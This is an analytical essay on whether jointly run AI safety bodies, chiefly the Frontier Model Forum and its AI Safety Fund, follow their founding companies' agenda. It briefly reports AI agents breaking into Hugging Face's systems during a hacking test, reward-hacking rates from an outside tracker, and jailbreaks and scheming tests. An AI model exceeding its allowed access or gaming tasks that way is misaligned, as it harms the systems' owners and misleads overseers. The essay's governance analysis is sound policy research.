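# Whether AI safety bodies run jointly by developers set their own agenda or follow their founders

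## What a jointly run safety body is, and how to tell whose agenda it follows

A jointly run safety body is an organisation that competing companies found, pay for and govern together, with the stated aim of making their industry safer. Nuclear power, chemicals and stockbroking have had such bodies for decades. Several developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulator modelled on the one for American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

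Representatives of the member companies sit on the board of a jointly run safety body and approve its budget, while the body's own staff do the work under an executive director. The founding documents state its mandate, or official purpose. Its agenda is what it actually spends money and time on. The mandate is usually easy to find, but it is harder to establish who sets the agenda and whether staff have ever set it against the wishes of the companies that pay them.

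### Why rivals set one up

One motive is a shared reputation. When customers, regulators and the press cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, they judge the whole industry, so each company's reputation depends on its rivals. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects evidence of this from other industries. A drug recall by one company reduced the value of a portfolio of 50 rival firms by 1 percent, and when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, the founding chairman of the American nuclear operators' safety body said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Companies seldom act on this shared interest in quiet times, because competition, inertia and cost keep them apart, but a crisis tends to bring them together.

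Shared threats are another reason. A developer that catches someone using its model to plan an attack has evidence of only part of a pattern, and its competitors may have the rest. The UN's scientific panel on AI has said, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) repeats, that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

Companies may also hope to forestall regulation. In September 2026 Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration calling for binding international oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation (The Straits Times, *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*, 2026). Companies can cite a working industry body as an argument against such oversight. A company can have both motives, but they lead to different agendas. If it is worried about its rivals' accidents, it wants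 the worst performer to improve, whereas worry about legislators may lead it to settle for whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost.

Jointly run safety bodies do three kinds of work. They set standards by writing down what members ought to do. They evaluate by testing models or checking companies against the standards. They monitor by collecting reports of incidents and threats and passing on warnings. A standard can stay close to what members already do and so require little or no change, whereas an evaluation can produce a bad result for a named company. The quality of monitoring depends on how well members report.

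None of this is legally binding. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems once they are in use, concludes that voluntary governance sets a minimum standard for its signatories but cannot constrain companies that stay out or users who run openly released models on their own machines. Enforcement against members is often weak too. Barnett and King note that in many industries antitrust law forbids a central trade body from controlling and punishing its members. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, writes that trade associations instead use their own oversight, outside verification and peer pressure.

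### The means of steering

*Who Can Say No?* proposes an independent panel to judge AI companies' answers about who controls their systems. Under its draft terms, the panel's independence is judged by who can remove a panellist and who pays them. In a jointly run body, the member companies normally pay the director and can remove them, acting through the board. The companies also have several other means of influence.

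The founders write the mandate before there are any staff to object. If the mandate covers only sharing good practice, an executive director who wants to grade the members has no basis for doing so. Members then fill the board, which hires and dismisses the executive director and approves the work plan. Some boards also have independent directors, who neither work for a member company nor receive money from one. Their influence depends on who nominates them and whether there are enough of them to change a vote. The voting rule determines whether one reluctant company can block a decision the others support.

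Fees influence a body's agenda more slowly. A body that relies on annual dues has to keep its members content every year, while one with an endowment or a multi-year pledge can withstand a disagreement with them. Unequal fees also lead to unequal influence. Two of the European experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) thought that larger corporations may have more control over trade associations' decisions.

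In AI, access may give members more influence over the body than money does. Staff who test frontier models need the models, often before release, and staff who study incidents need the companies' records. A member can delay, narrow or end that access without casting a vote. Members also lend employees to the body. The body wants these people because they know the systems from inside, but they expect to return to the employer who will decide on their next promotion. Finally, a member can threaten to leave.

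Outsiders can often read a body's charter and board list, but they usually can't see the terms of access, the list of people on loan, or private conversations in which a company mentions leaving.

### When staff gain room of their own

The best developed account of how a joint body relates to its founders comes from the study of international organisations, whose founders are states rather than companies. Research on companies acting together is less helpful because it is fragmented and many fundamental questions remain poorly understood, as Buchanan finds in *Business Collective Action* (2025). In the theory of international organisations, a principal grants an agent authority on conditions and can take it back. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), distinguish the agent's discretion from its autonomy. Discretion is the leeway a principal deliberately gives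 by naming a goal and leaving the method open. Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains after the principal has chosen whom to hire, how to monitor them and how to punish them. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results. An AI standards team that is told to write a good standard, but whose board goes through every draft, similarly has wide discretion and little autonomy.

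Several founders who disagree have less control over a body's staff than a single owner would. A single owner can quickly reverse a staff decision it dislikes, while five owners must first agree on a replacement, and the decision stands until they do. But disagreement also makes founders wary of granting authority at all. Hawkins and colleagues expect less delegation when states' preferences diverge or when the voting rule does not match their real power. Members may also tighten control later. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt 2022) describes how oversight of international bureaucracies grew stronger along with their powers, partly because states thought some of them had overstepped their mandates.

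Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguish delegation, which is how much authority founders hand to staff, from pooling, which is whether founders give up their vetoes over one another. They argue that the two differ in practice as well as in concept. For example, a body can have a large, capable staff and a board on which any member can veto any decision.

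### Five members and one rule

A small example shows how much the outcome depends on the vote. Five companies must choose how strict a common rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, where the present rule is 0. Each company prefers the option closest to its own ideal. A company with an ideal of 2 therefore prefers 3 to 0, because 3 is one point away and 0 is two. It is indifferent between 4 and 0, and prefers 0 to 5.

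| Company's ideal | Point up to which it prefers the new rule to 0 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 (top of the scale) |
| 9 | 10 (top of the scale) |

Even though four of the five companies want 4 or more, nothing above 4 can pass if all five must agree, because the company with an ideal of 2 would rather keep the present rule. Even if the staff write the proposal, they can get at most 4, and only if that company agrees to 4 despite being indifferent between it and the present rule.

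If decisions are made by majority vote and every member can propose amendments, the result is 5. The companies at 5, 7 and 9 vote for 5 against any lower number, and the companies at 2, 4 and 5 vote for it against any higher number. If members can't amend and staff put a single proposal to a yes-or-no vote, staff who want strictness can get 9.9 passed, because three companies prefer anything short of 10 to the present rule. Drafting the proposal therefore lets staff raise the result by nearly five points, but only if members can't rewrite the draft.

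Giving each member a veto keeps formal rules weak, but it also protects staff who act first, which founders may not intend. Suppose the mandate is vague and staff publish a testing method with a strictness of 6. If members must all agree to overrule them, they cannot do it, because the companies at 7 and 9 would reject a lower number and the rest would reject a higher one. Under majority rule, the companies at 2, 4 and 5 would bring it back to 5. The veto protects staff only while the body has money, however. If the yearly budget also needs unanimous approval and lapses without it, the least willing company can close the body by withholding its approval.

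The option to leave can change the majority result. If the rule is set at 5, the company with an ideal of 2 is three points from what it wants, but outside the body, under the present rule of 0, it would be only two points away. It therefore leaves unless membership is worth at least one point to it. At 4, it is indifferent between leaving and staying if membership has no value to it. If it leaves, the body loses a fifth of its income with equal fees, and perhaps much more with unequal fees. The other four can keep 5 without it or settle for 4 and keep it. If they cannot spare the fee, they will settle for 4, the same ceiling as under unanimity, so the right to leave has the same effect as a veto. Each point that membership is worth to the company, in reputation or in warnings received, raises the ceiling by a point.

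A joint body may have good reason to give way to a member that might otherwise leave. Four companies at 5 and one at 0 average 4, the same as five companies at 4, but if the public blames the whole industry for its worst member, the uniform 4 is safer. A company that leaves may also keep benefiting from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006) describes how such free riding can drive other firms out and eventually cause an institution to collapse. Even the independent panel in *Who Can Say No?* depends on willing participants, and would dissolve if no laboratory or fund had taken part within two years.

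### The capture argument and the reply to it

This adds to an old suspicion that industry bodies exist to keep the rules weak. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 of the interviews, more often than lobbying or any other channel. Companies publish their own safety practices, these become the default, and discussion of what the law should require starts from what companies already do. Industry can also influence standards bodies by sending more people, paying for more of the work or slowing it down. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, and few worried about the textbook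 case, in which large firms welcome heavy regulation because it keeps out small ones.

An agenda can also do harm by leaving things out. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that people's loss of skills and their addiction to AI products get too little attention, and links current priorities to corporate-led safety initiatives. Frontier AI meets all the conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says favour capture: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and concentrated resources.

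There is less evidence that capture has already happened. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews did not think that American AI policy had reached that point, and Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture too early. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), however, describes a growing threat to the rule of law. The word "capture" is also an awkward fit for a jointly run body, because the body belongs to the industry from the start and is not taken from anyone. On the definition above, the founders' control becomes capture only if governments then accept the body's work in place of rules that would have served the public better.

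Defenders of such bodies reply that only developers have the expertise and the access. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* (2026) makes a milder claim, that these companies have technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may lack, and that detailed rules from outside could soon be obsolete. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), industry insiders go further and say that the US government's own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is short of both expertise and money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that industry can capture a central government agency too, even without corruption.

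The reply is right that developers have to take part. Nobody can write a useful test for a frontier model without help from people who build them, and Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. The reply is much less convincing on who should hold the votes or decide what gets published. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on finance, where private standard setters take advice from industry but work under public oversight, and suggests an independent body to inspect the auditors. Companies also decide whether to give outsiders access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. If one developer can do that, the outsiders' ignorance is at least partly the developers' choice. Governments can also fund a better testing office if they want one.

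### Four tests, and why agreement proves little

A safety body's standard can match what its founders already do without the founders controlling the body. The founders may have got the matter right, and competent staff may have reached the same view. Companies also join bodies they already agree with. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards, as ETV Bharat reports, and a body would look more harmonious simply because Meta was not in it. Disputes are also hard to observe, because they get settled in private or never arise when staff know how strict a standard the founders will accept and don't propose a stricter one. Wei and colleagues chose interviews as their method because most information about industry influence is not public.

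Barnett and King warn of a related mistake, "bad functionalism", in which people think of a problem an institution might solve and conclude that it exists to solve it. Cynics make the same mistake when they infer a less flattering purpose. The remedy is to compare conditions before and after the institution was created and, above all, to look at occasions when founders and staff wanted different things. We can identify such occasions by asking four questions.

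1. Does the body take up subjects that its founders had not already adopted? The comparison is between its programme of work and the founders' own earlier policies.
2. Has it published an adverse finding, meaning a result that names a member and costs that member something? An average over unnamed companies does not count.
3. Has a member changed its conduct, at a cost, because of the body? The member may have planned the change anyway, or a law may have required it, so the timing and the stated reasons need checking.
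4. Has the body survived a founder's objection or exit? Survival here means keeping the disputed policy and enough money to carry it out. Keeping the name and the office is not enough.

New subjects are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, since founders often don't object to them. A burdensome change of conduct is stronger evidence but the hardest to trace to its cause. A young body may show none of the four only because it has not yet had occasion to, so their absence means less after two years than after twenty.

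A pass also needs careful interpretation. In the example of the five companies, a majority rule of 5 overrides the company that wanted 2 but is exactly what another founder wanted, so an outsider might mistake it for staff defying a founder. The same may be true of an adverse finding against one developer if its competitors welcomed it, so the other members' positions at the time matter.

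## The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. The week before, leading AI companies had met at the White House and committed to voluntary safety measures, as McKay noted in *Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI Establish Frontier Model Forum*. Only companies that develop or deploy frontier models can join the Forum, which makes it the clearest case in AI of a jointly run safety body. It has existed for more than three years, long enough to compare its work with its founders' promises.

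The founders set out four aims in their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. They wanted to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with governments, academics and civil society, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The fourth aim no longer appears among the Forum's mandates. For the first year, the founders promised to coordinate research in fields including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (supervising systems that may become more capable than their supervisors). They also promised a public library of tests and benchmarks. In 2026, the Forum's website lists two initiatives, a research fund and information-sharing, but no library.

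The founders also promised that within months an advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds would help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. Confino (2023) repeated this in Fortune on the day of the launch. There is no public sign that they formed the board. By September 2026, the Forum described its governance as an executive director, Chris Meserole, and an operating board of member representatives, and did not mention an advisory board. An advisory board could not have outvoted the members, but it would have given outsiders a recognised way to ask for work on subjects that the members preferred to avoid.

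Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. No other company has joined since, although the Forum deliberately uses a broad definition of a frontier model as one that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for dealing with those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations and pay towards the Forum's work for at least three years. These are substantive conditions for joining, but the page contains no procedure for dealing with a member that later stops meeting them.

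Meta's membership is a little uncertain. On 4 June 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, still listed it as one of six members. That autumn the Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards), with statements of support from executives of the other five members but none from Meta. The missing statement is weak evidence that Meta has left, though it fits with Mark Zuckerberg's rejection of industry-wide coordination on safety standards. If the three years of funding run from the date of joining, Meta has to keep paying until May 2027.

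### The board and the budget

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and similar business leagues. Such bodies exist to promote their members' common interests, whereas a charity has to serve the public. Member fees fund the Forum, and every director named in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* works for a member.

| Member | Director | Job |
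|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
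| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six directors have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles, and none has a title in safety research. Policy staff are a reasonable choice for a body whose publications regulators read, and technical experts take part in the Forum's working groups. But a company employs its head of policy or public affairs largely to manage its relations with governments. A board of such people would probably consider early how legislators will react to a publication, and be wary of one that might prompt a new rule. The board has no independent director to argue against that caution.

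The Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million for its 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Programmes accounted for 55 percent of its spending in 2024 and 61 percent in 2025, administration for 42 and then 35 percent, and development (presumably fundraising) for the rest. If the Forum spent everything it received, it spent about $1.1 million on programmes in 2024 and $1.8 million in 2025. The 2025 revenue averages $500,000 for each of six members, although the Forum has not published what each pays.

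These sums are small for companies of this size, so none of them would stay or leave because of the fee. But an average member's fee equals half the increase in the Forum's revenue between the two years. The small budget also makes the Forum dependent on other people's expertise. Its biosafety group, for example, brings together specialists from inside and outside the member companies every two months, and three of its briefs drew on those meetings. This is a sensible way to get expert advice cheaply, but it means the companies supply much of the knowledge as well as the money.

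### Frontier safety frameworks

The Forum claims a key role in pioneering frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities that will trigger each of a developer's safeguards. The dates do not support that claim for the basic idea. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and developers first piloted it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Governments then encouraged the practice. On 21 May 2024, *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes* (Besley, 2024) reported that AI companies had signed a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments in connection with a summit in Seoul. All six current members of the Forum were among the 16 signatories and promised to publish frameworks if they had not already done so (Benjamin, *Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree on AI safety commitments*).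 The Forum published its first brief on the components of a framework in November 2024, more than a year after the first pilot and about six months after the Seoul summit.

The Forum worked out the details. In a typical framework, a developer first identifies the risks that matter. It then sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and adds safeguards if a model has reached a threshold and could otherwise enable serious harm. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes these components as in line with the Seoul commitments and adds that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Between April and August 2025, the Forum published four technical reports on the practical questions these steps raise, covering capability assessments, thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessments.

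The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is fairly typical of its work. The report outlines current approaches but leaves open how to set the baseline for measuring risk, where the Forum thinks harmonised industry practice might help. It also leaves the acceptable balance of risks and benefits to a wide public discussion. This is appropriate, because the Forum's six member companies have no standing to decide how much danger the public should accept. But it also means that the report doesn't require members to change their practices.

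Its work on biology goes a little further. In May 2025 the Forum published a brief on what it called an emerging industry consensus about when a model's biological capabilities may call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Two months earlier it had proposed three tiers for reporting the results of biological safety tests, with some results made public, some shared only with trusted experts, and some kept inside the company. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of what a model can do may help someone misuse it. But companies also have an interest in withholding results that make them look bad, and the tiers reflect the preliminary thinking of the same companies that would be withholding results.

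An outside assessment from July 2026 suggests that the reports had required little of anyone. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, concluded that the companies' frameworks "have weak teeth". It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, four of them part of the Forum, had published fuller versions, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to take decisions. Two of the Forum's technical reports had covered thresholds and outside assessments a year earlier. The institute also noted that the companies published these fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so the law explains the improvement at least as well as the Forum's advice does.

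The Forum may yet have more influence through formal standards. Meserole told the subcommittee that the Forum was contributing to standards efforts, and pointed to a draft framework for managing frontier risks at INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards. A regulator or a large customer can require compliance with a formal standard, so if descriptions of current practice end up in one, they will become the minimum for everyone, including companies that had no part in writing them.

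By September 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. It says it focuses primarily on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyber threats, and eight of the 23 titles mention one of these fields. Most of the others deal with safety frameworks and testing in general. No title listed in the Forum's *Publications* is about the models that companies use internally before or without releasing them, humans losing control of AI systems, or how fast companies should develop more capable models. The closest are a January 2026 brief on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning and a June 2026 brief on the security of AI agents. Members have gone further on their own. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with solid tests of whether models can do AI research autonomously and whether they scheme, meaning pursue hidden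 aims.

The choice of subjects may have an innocent explanation. Experts in weapons and cyber security have well-developed ways of thinking about threats, while research on loss of control is younger and more disputed. But the threats the Forum puts first come mostly from bad people misusing a good product. A brief on internal deployment would be about the companies' own conduct, and a brief on the pace of development would be about something central to their competition with one another. Six rivals would probably find it hardest to agree on those subjects.

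### Sharing information about threats

The information-sharing agreement is probably the Forum's most original work, because no member could have produced it alone. The members signed it in March 2025. It is voluntary and, as described in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as a new jailbreak or a way of corrupting its training data.
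- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can pass on who may be behind them and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that might cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping to make weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum announced in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had shared information in these categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and assemble test data on biology and cyber security prompts that can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. The arrangements protect members' intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law.

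It is hard to judge from this how well the exchange works. The Forum gave no number of reports, no breakdown by member and no example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. The flaws themselves must stay secret because publishing them would help attackers, but publishing a yearly count of reports would not. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether members use the exchange often or hardly at all, or whether one member files most of the reports.

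The founders had wanted a mechanism for sharing information among companies, governments and other interested parties. In early 2026, the Forum was still only planning to open new channels to governments as needed and to try sharing with developers that are not members. Meserole told the subcommittee that governments also get information through the voluntary arrangements many developers have with US agencies such as CAISI. However, each company decides what to share that way, and a government would not necessarily learn through the members' agreement about a pattern that runs across all six members.

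The three categories cover attacks on models and what models can do, but they also leave out a separate place for a developer's own accidents. Such accidents became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. A member could report such an event as evidence of a capability, but telling competitors that its own controls had failed is a different and more embarrassing report.

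In its February report, the Forum discussed making its exchange compatible with emerging incident-reporting systems, and on 12 May it published a brief on information-sharing, incident reporting and incident response. But its list of publications up to September includes no title on the Hugging Face attack or any other agent incident that summer. Members may have warned one another through the confidential channel, but the Forum has no documented role in discovering, investigating or explaining these events. METR, which is not an industry body, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face case in August.

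### The copying of models

The Forum was much quicker to take up adversarial distillation, a problem that hurts its members. A company doing this trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's more powerful one, on a large scale and against the competitor's terms of service. Google and OpenAI both published material on the practice on 12 February 2026, according to the notes to Meserole's testimony, and Anthropic published a post about detecting and preventing it on 23 February. The Forum published its own brief on the practice that same day.

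Distillation is partly a safety concern. Meserole told the subcommittee that it passes on the stronger model's capabilities but not its safeguards, so anyone can misuse an openly released copy and no developer can intervene. He also said that no effort to secure US critical infrastructure would be effective without a parallel effort against distillation. But a company also loses much of what it paid to develop when a rival copies its model. The members would have wanted the Forum to take up the subject for either reason, so the brief is poor evidence that staff set their own agenda.

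Neither the progress report nor the testimony shows whether members have used their agreement to catch copiers. Large-scale copying could fit the agreement's definition of a threat, and companies might well learn something by comparing suspicious accounts. But in June 2026 Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and he said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Legal doubts were probably still holding back at least some of the sharing.

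### A scale for rating jailbreaks

In the autumn of 2026 the Forum moved from general guidance towards measurement. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presented a common method for judging how serious a cyber jailbreak is. Kumari's newspaper article *Explained* described the framework as a way to help developers identify vulnerabilities that need attention. Without a shared method, two companies may judge the same jailbreak differently and waste effort on minor problems while leaving a serious one unaddressed.

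An assessor scores a jailbreak in four categories and combines the scores into an overall rating from low to critical. Two categories measure the jailbreak's severity and two the likelihood that someone will use it. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, each category runs from zero to three, and the first, capability gain, limits how far the others can move the overall rating. A jailbreak that only helps an attacker do what existing tools already do scores zero for capability gain, however easy it is to use. The comparison is with the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak that scores high today may score low in two years.

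Anthropic had published a very similar scheme a few months earlier. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on it on 3 July. The categories match one for one:

| What the assessor judges | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version |
|---|---|---|
| How much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of target or task it works on | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
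| How little effort and skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily an attacker can find or obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

Anthropic also measured capability gain against existing tools, and stopped the scoring if there was none. Its draft differed in detail, with a top score of four for capability gain where the Forum's is three, and a final rating that could be higher than the sum of the scores suggested but never lower.

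Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped write the second. In statements the Forum published with its release, Anthropic's head of public affairs thanked the Forum's team and the security experts "across member companies who put this together", and Amazon and Google DeepMind said they had contributed. Several members therefore took part, and Anthropic's draft was very probably the starting point.

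Anthropic had an immediate reason to want an agreed scale. It published the draft when it restored its Fable 5 model after an incident had made the model temporarily unavailable, and said a common scale would let developers and governments discuss the risk of each jailbreak in consistent terms. A developer can use such a scale to argue that a jailbreak is too minor to justify withdrawing a product, and a government can use it to argue the opposite. The scale is therefore in the public interest as well as Anthropic's, provided the scoring is sound.

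Anyone may send comments on the first version until 21 December 2026. The Forum will then review them "in consultation with our members" and include what it considers relevant. Outsiders can therefore make suggestions, but only members are promised a say in what happens to them. The Forum also plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether higher ratings correspond to greater risk. Both checks are worthwhile because a scale must pass them to be useful, regardless of who wrote it.

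The scale could give the Forum its first way to produce an adverse finding, if assessors applied it to named models and published the results. They would have plenty to rate. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that one of its writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. But the Forum has presented the scale only as an aid to developers, researchers and policymakers, and has not promised to publish ratings of its members' models.

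### Advice to governments

The Forum says it does not lobby. American law allows trade associations to lobby, so this restriction is self-imposed. It nevertheless sent five written comments to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, on subjects ranging from biological AI models to the security of agents, and Meserole testified before Congress in June 2026.

There is no contradiction in the narrow legal sense, because US lobbying disclosure law does not count testimony to a congressional committee, or written replies to an agency's public request for comments, as lobbying contacts. Meserole also told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures.

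His testimony nonetheless included advice on policy. He argued that the latest models had not made an unexpected leap. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that scores on a well-known programming test would reach 87 percent a year later. When that time came, most leading models scored around 80 percent, and Anthropic's Mythos scored 93. He concluded that policymakers needed better information, and recommended that they strengthen existing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels". He also asked for clarity on when the public might see information that companies voluntarily give to agencies.

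Each of these points is defensible, since new institutions take time to build and companies will share less if they fear that a competitor or a journalist will read what they submit. But the existing channels are voluntary and a new one might not be, so the Forum's advice also serves its members' interest in avoiding compulsory reporting. The policy against lobbying has some value because it keeps the Forum out of campaigns for and against particular bills, but it does not make the Forum a neutral adviser.

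### The four tests

The first test is whether the body takes up subjects that its founders had not already adopted, and the Forum has done this a little. Safety frameworks came from METR, and the jailbreak scale resembles a member's draft. Some narrower topics, such as testing models for weapons and cyber risks in several languages, may well have been new to some members. None of the Forum's topics looks like one that a founder would have wanted to exclude.

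None of the Forum's publication titles names a member, so as far as the titles show, it has not published an adverse finding about one. Others have published adverse findings about the same companies. Late in 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how AI models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's figures for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing the task. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it funds these evaluations independently and controls the findings, although it has also developed benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. OpenAI and Google each have a representative on the Forum's board, which seems very unlikely to approve the same comparison.

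Information-sharing is the most likely example of the Forum leading members to act against their commercial interests. A company that tells five competitors about a weakness in its model takes a commercial risk, and it would have had no safe way to do so before the agreement. But members choose what to report, and there is no public case of one changing a product or delaying a release because of what it learned. The conditions of entry may have had some effect on Amazon and Meta, but both joined the day before the Seoul commitments were reported. Those commitments required much the same disclosure, so the two influences cannot be separated.

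On the last test, all four founders are still members, and no objection from any of them has become public. The board may have settled disputes privately. If Meta ever left, that would show whether the Forum could manage without a large member, but it would be weaker evidence of the Forum's independence unless Meta left over something the staff had insisted on.

### Was it meant to do more?

A defender of the Forum could object that most of these tests judge it on work it was never assigned. Its mandate is to identify good practice, advance research and help people share information, and its founders described it as one vehicle for discussion and action among organisations. They did not ask it to grade or punish anyone. One of Confino's interviewees at the launch thought that policymakers, not the organisation, were responsible for preventing undue industry influence. Three of the members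 also seem to want a separate body to set rules, since The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes their plan for one.

There is also a practical argument for keeping the roles apart. A company will hesitate to report a flaw to an organisation that might publish it under the company's name. If the Forum issued adverse findings, it could lose the confidential reports that are perhaps its most useful product, and the public might be less safe.

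This seems right about enforcement, but it does not explain the choice of subjects or the missing advisory board. A forum for consensus can discuss internal deployment or loss of control as easily as biological weapons, even if at first it can only record where its members disagree. The founders also proposed to let outsiders help guide the Forum's priorities, and they could have done so without giving the Forum any power over its members.

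## The AI Safety Fund

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also pay outsiders to do safety research through the AI Safety Fund, which they announced on 25 October 2023. The fund also received money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund until the institute closed in 2025 and the Forum took over. The donors stayed the same, so comparing grants from before and after the change should show what difference it makes when the developers' own association awards them.

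The founders put the fund at over $10 million at its launch, and the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 annual report puts it at $12 million. The report names no new donors, and Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum later, are not among those listed. None of the Forum's announcements separates the companies' share from the philanthropists', so outsiders can't tell who provided most of the money.

The companies settled the fund's purpose before its manager started work. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, they said it would mainly support new ways to evaluate models and red-team them (probe them for harmful capabilities). They also presented the fund as one way of keeping their White House promise to help third parties find and report weaknesses in their systems. This research is useful and carries some risk for the companies,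 but it directs researchers towards what models can do and away from how companies decide to build and release them.

### Grants under an outside manager

Meridian Institute was a non-profit consultancy that had worked since 1997 to bring opposing parties together on matters such as climate and food. The Forum called it the fund's independent administrator. But in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), Meridian described the Forum as a partner and planned to draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies. The launch plan also included an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience in grantmaking. Company employees could therefore advise on the fund's work even though Meridian ran it.

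Meridian approached researchers directly for the first round instead of holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024). Twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The fund supported only research on models already deployed. This rule was practical, since outsiders can rarely study an unreleased model without its developer's help, but it excluded models that companies use only internally.

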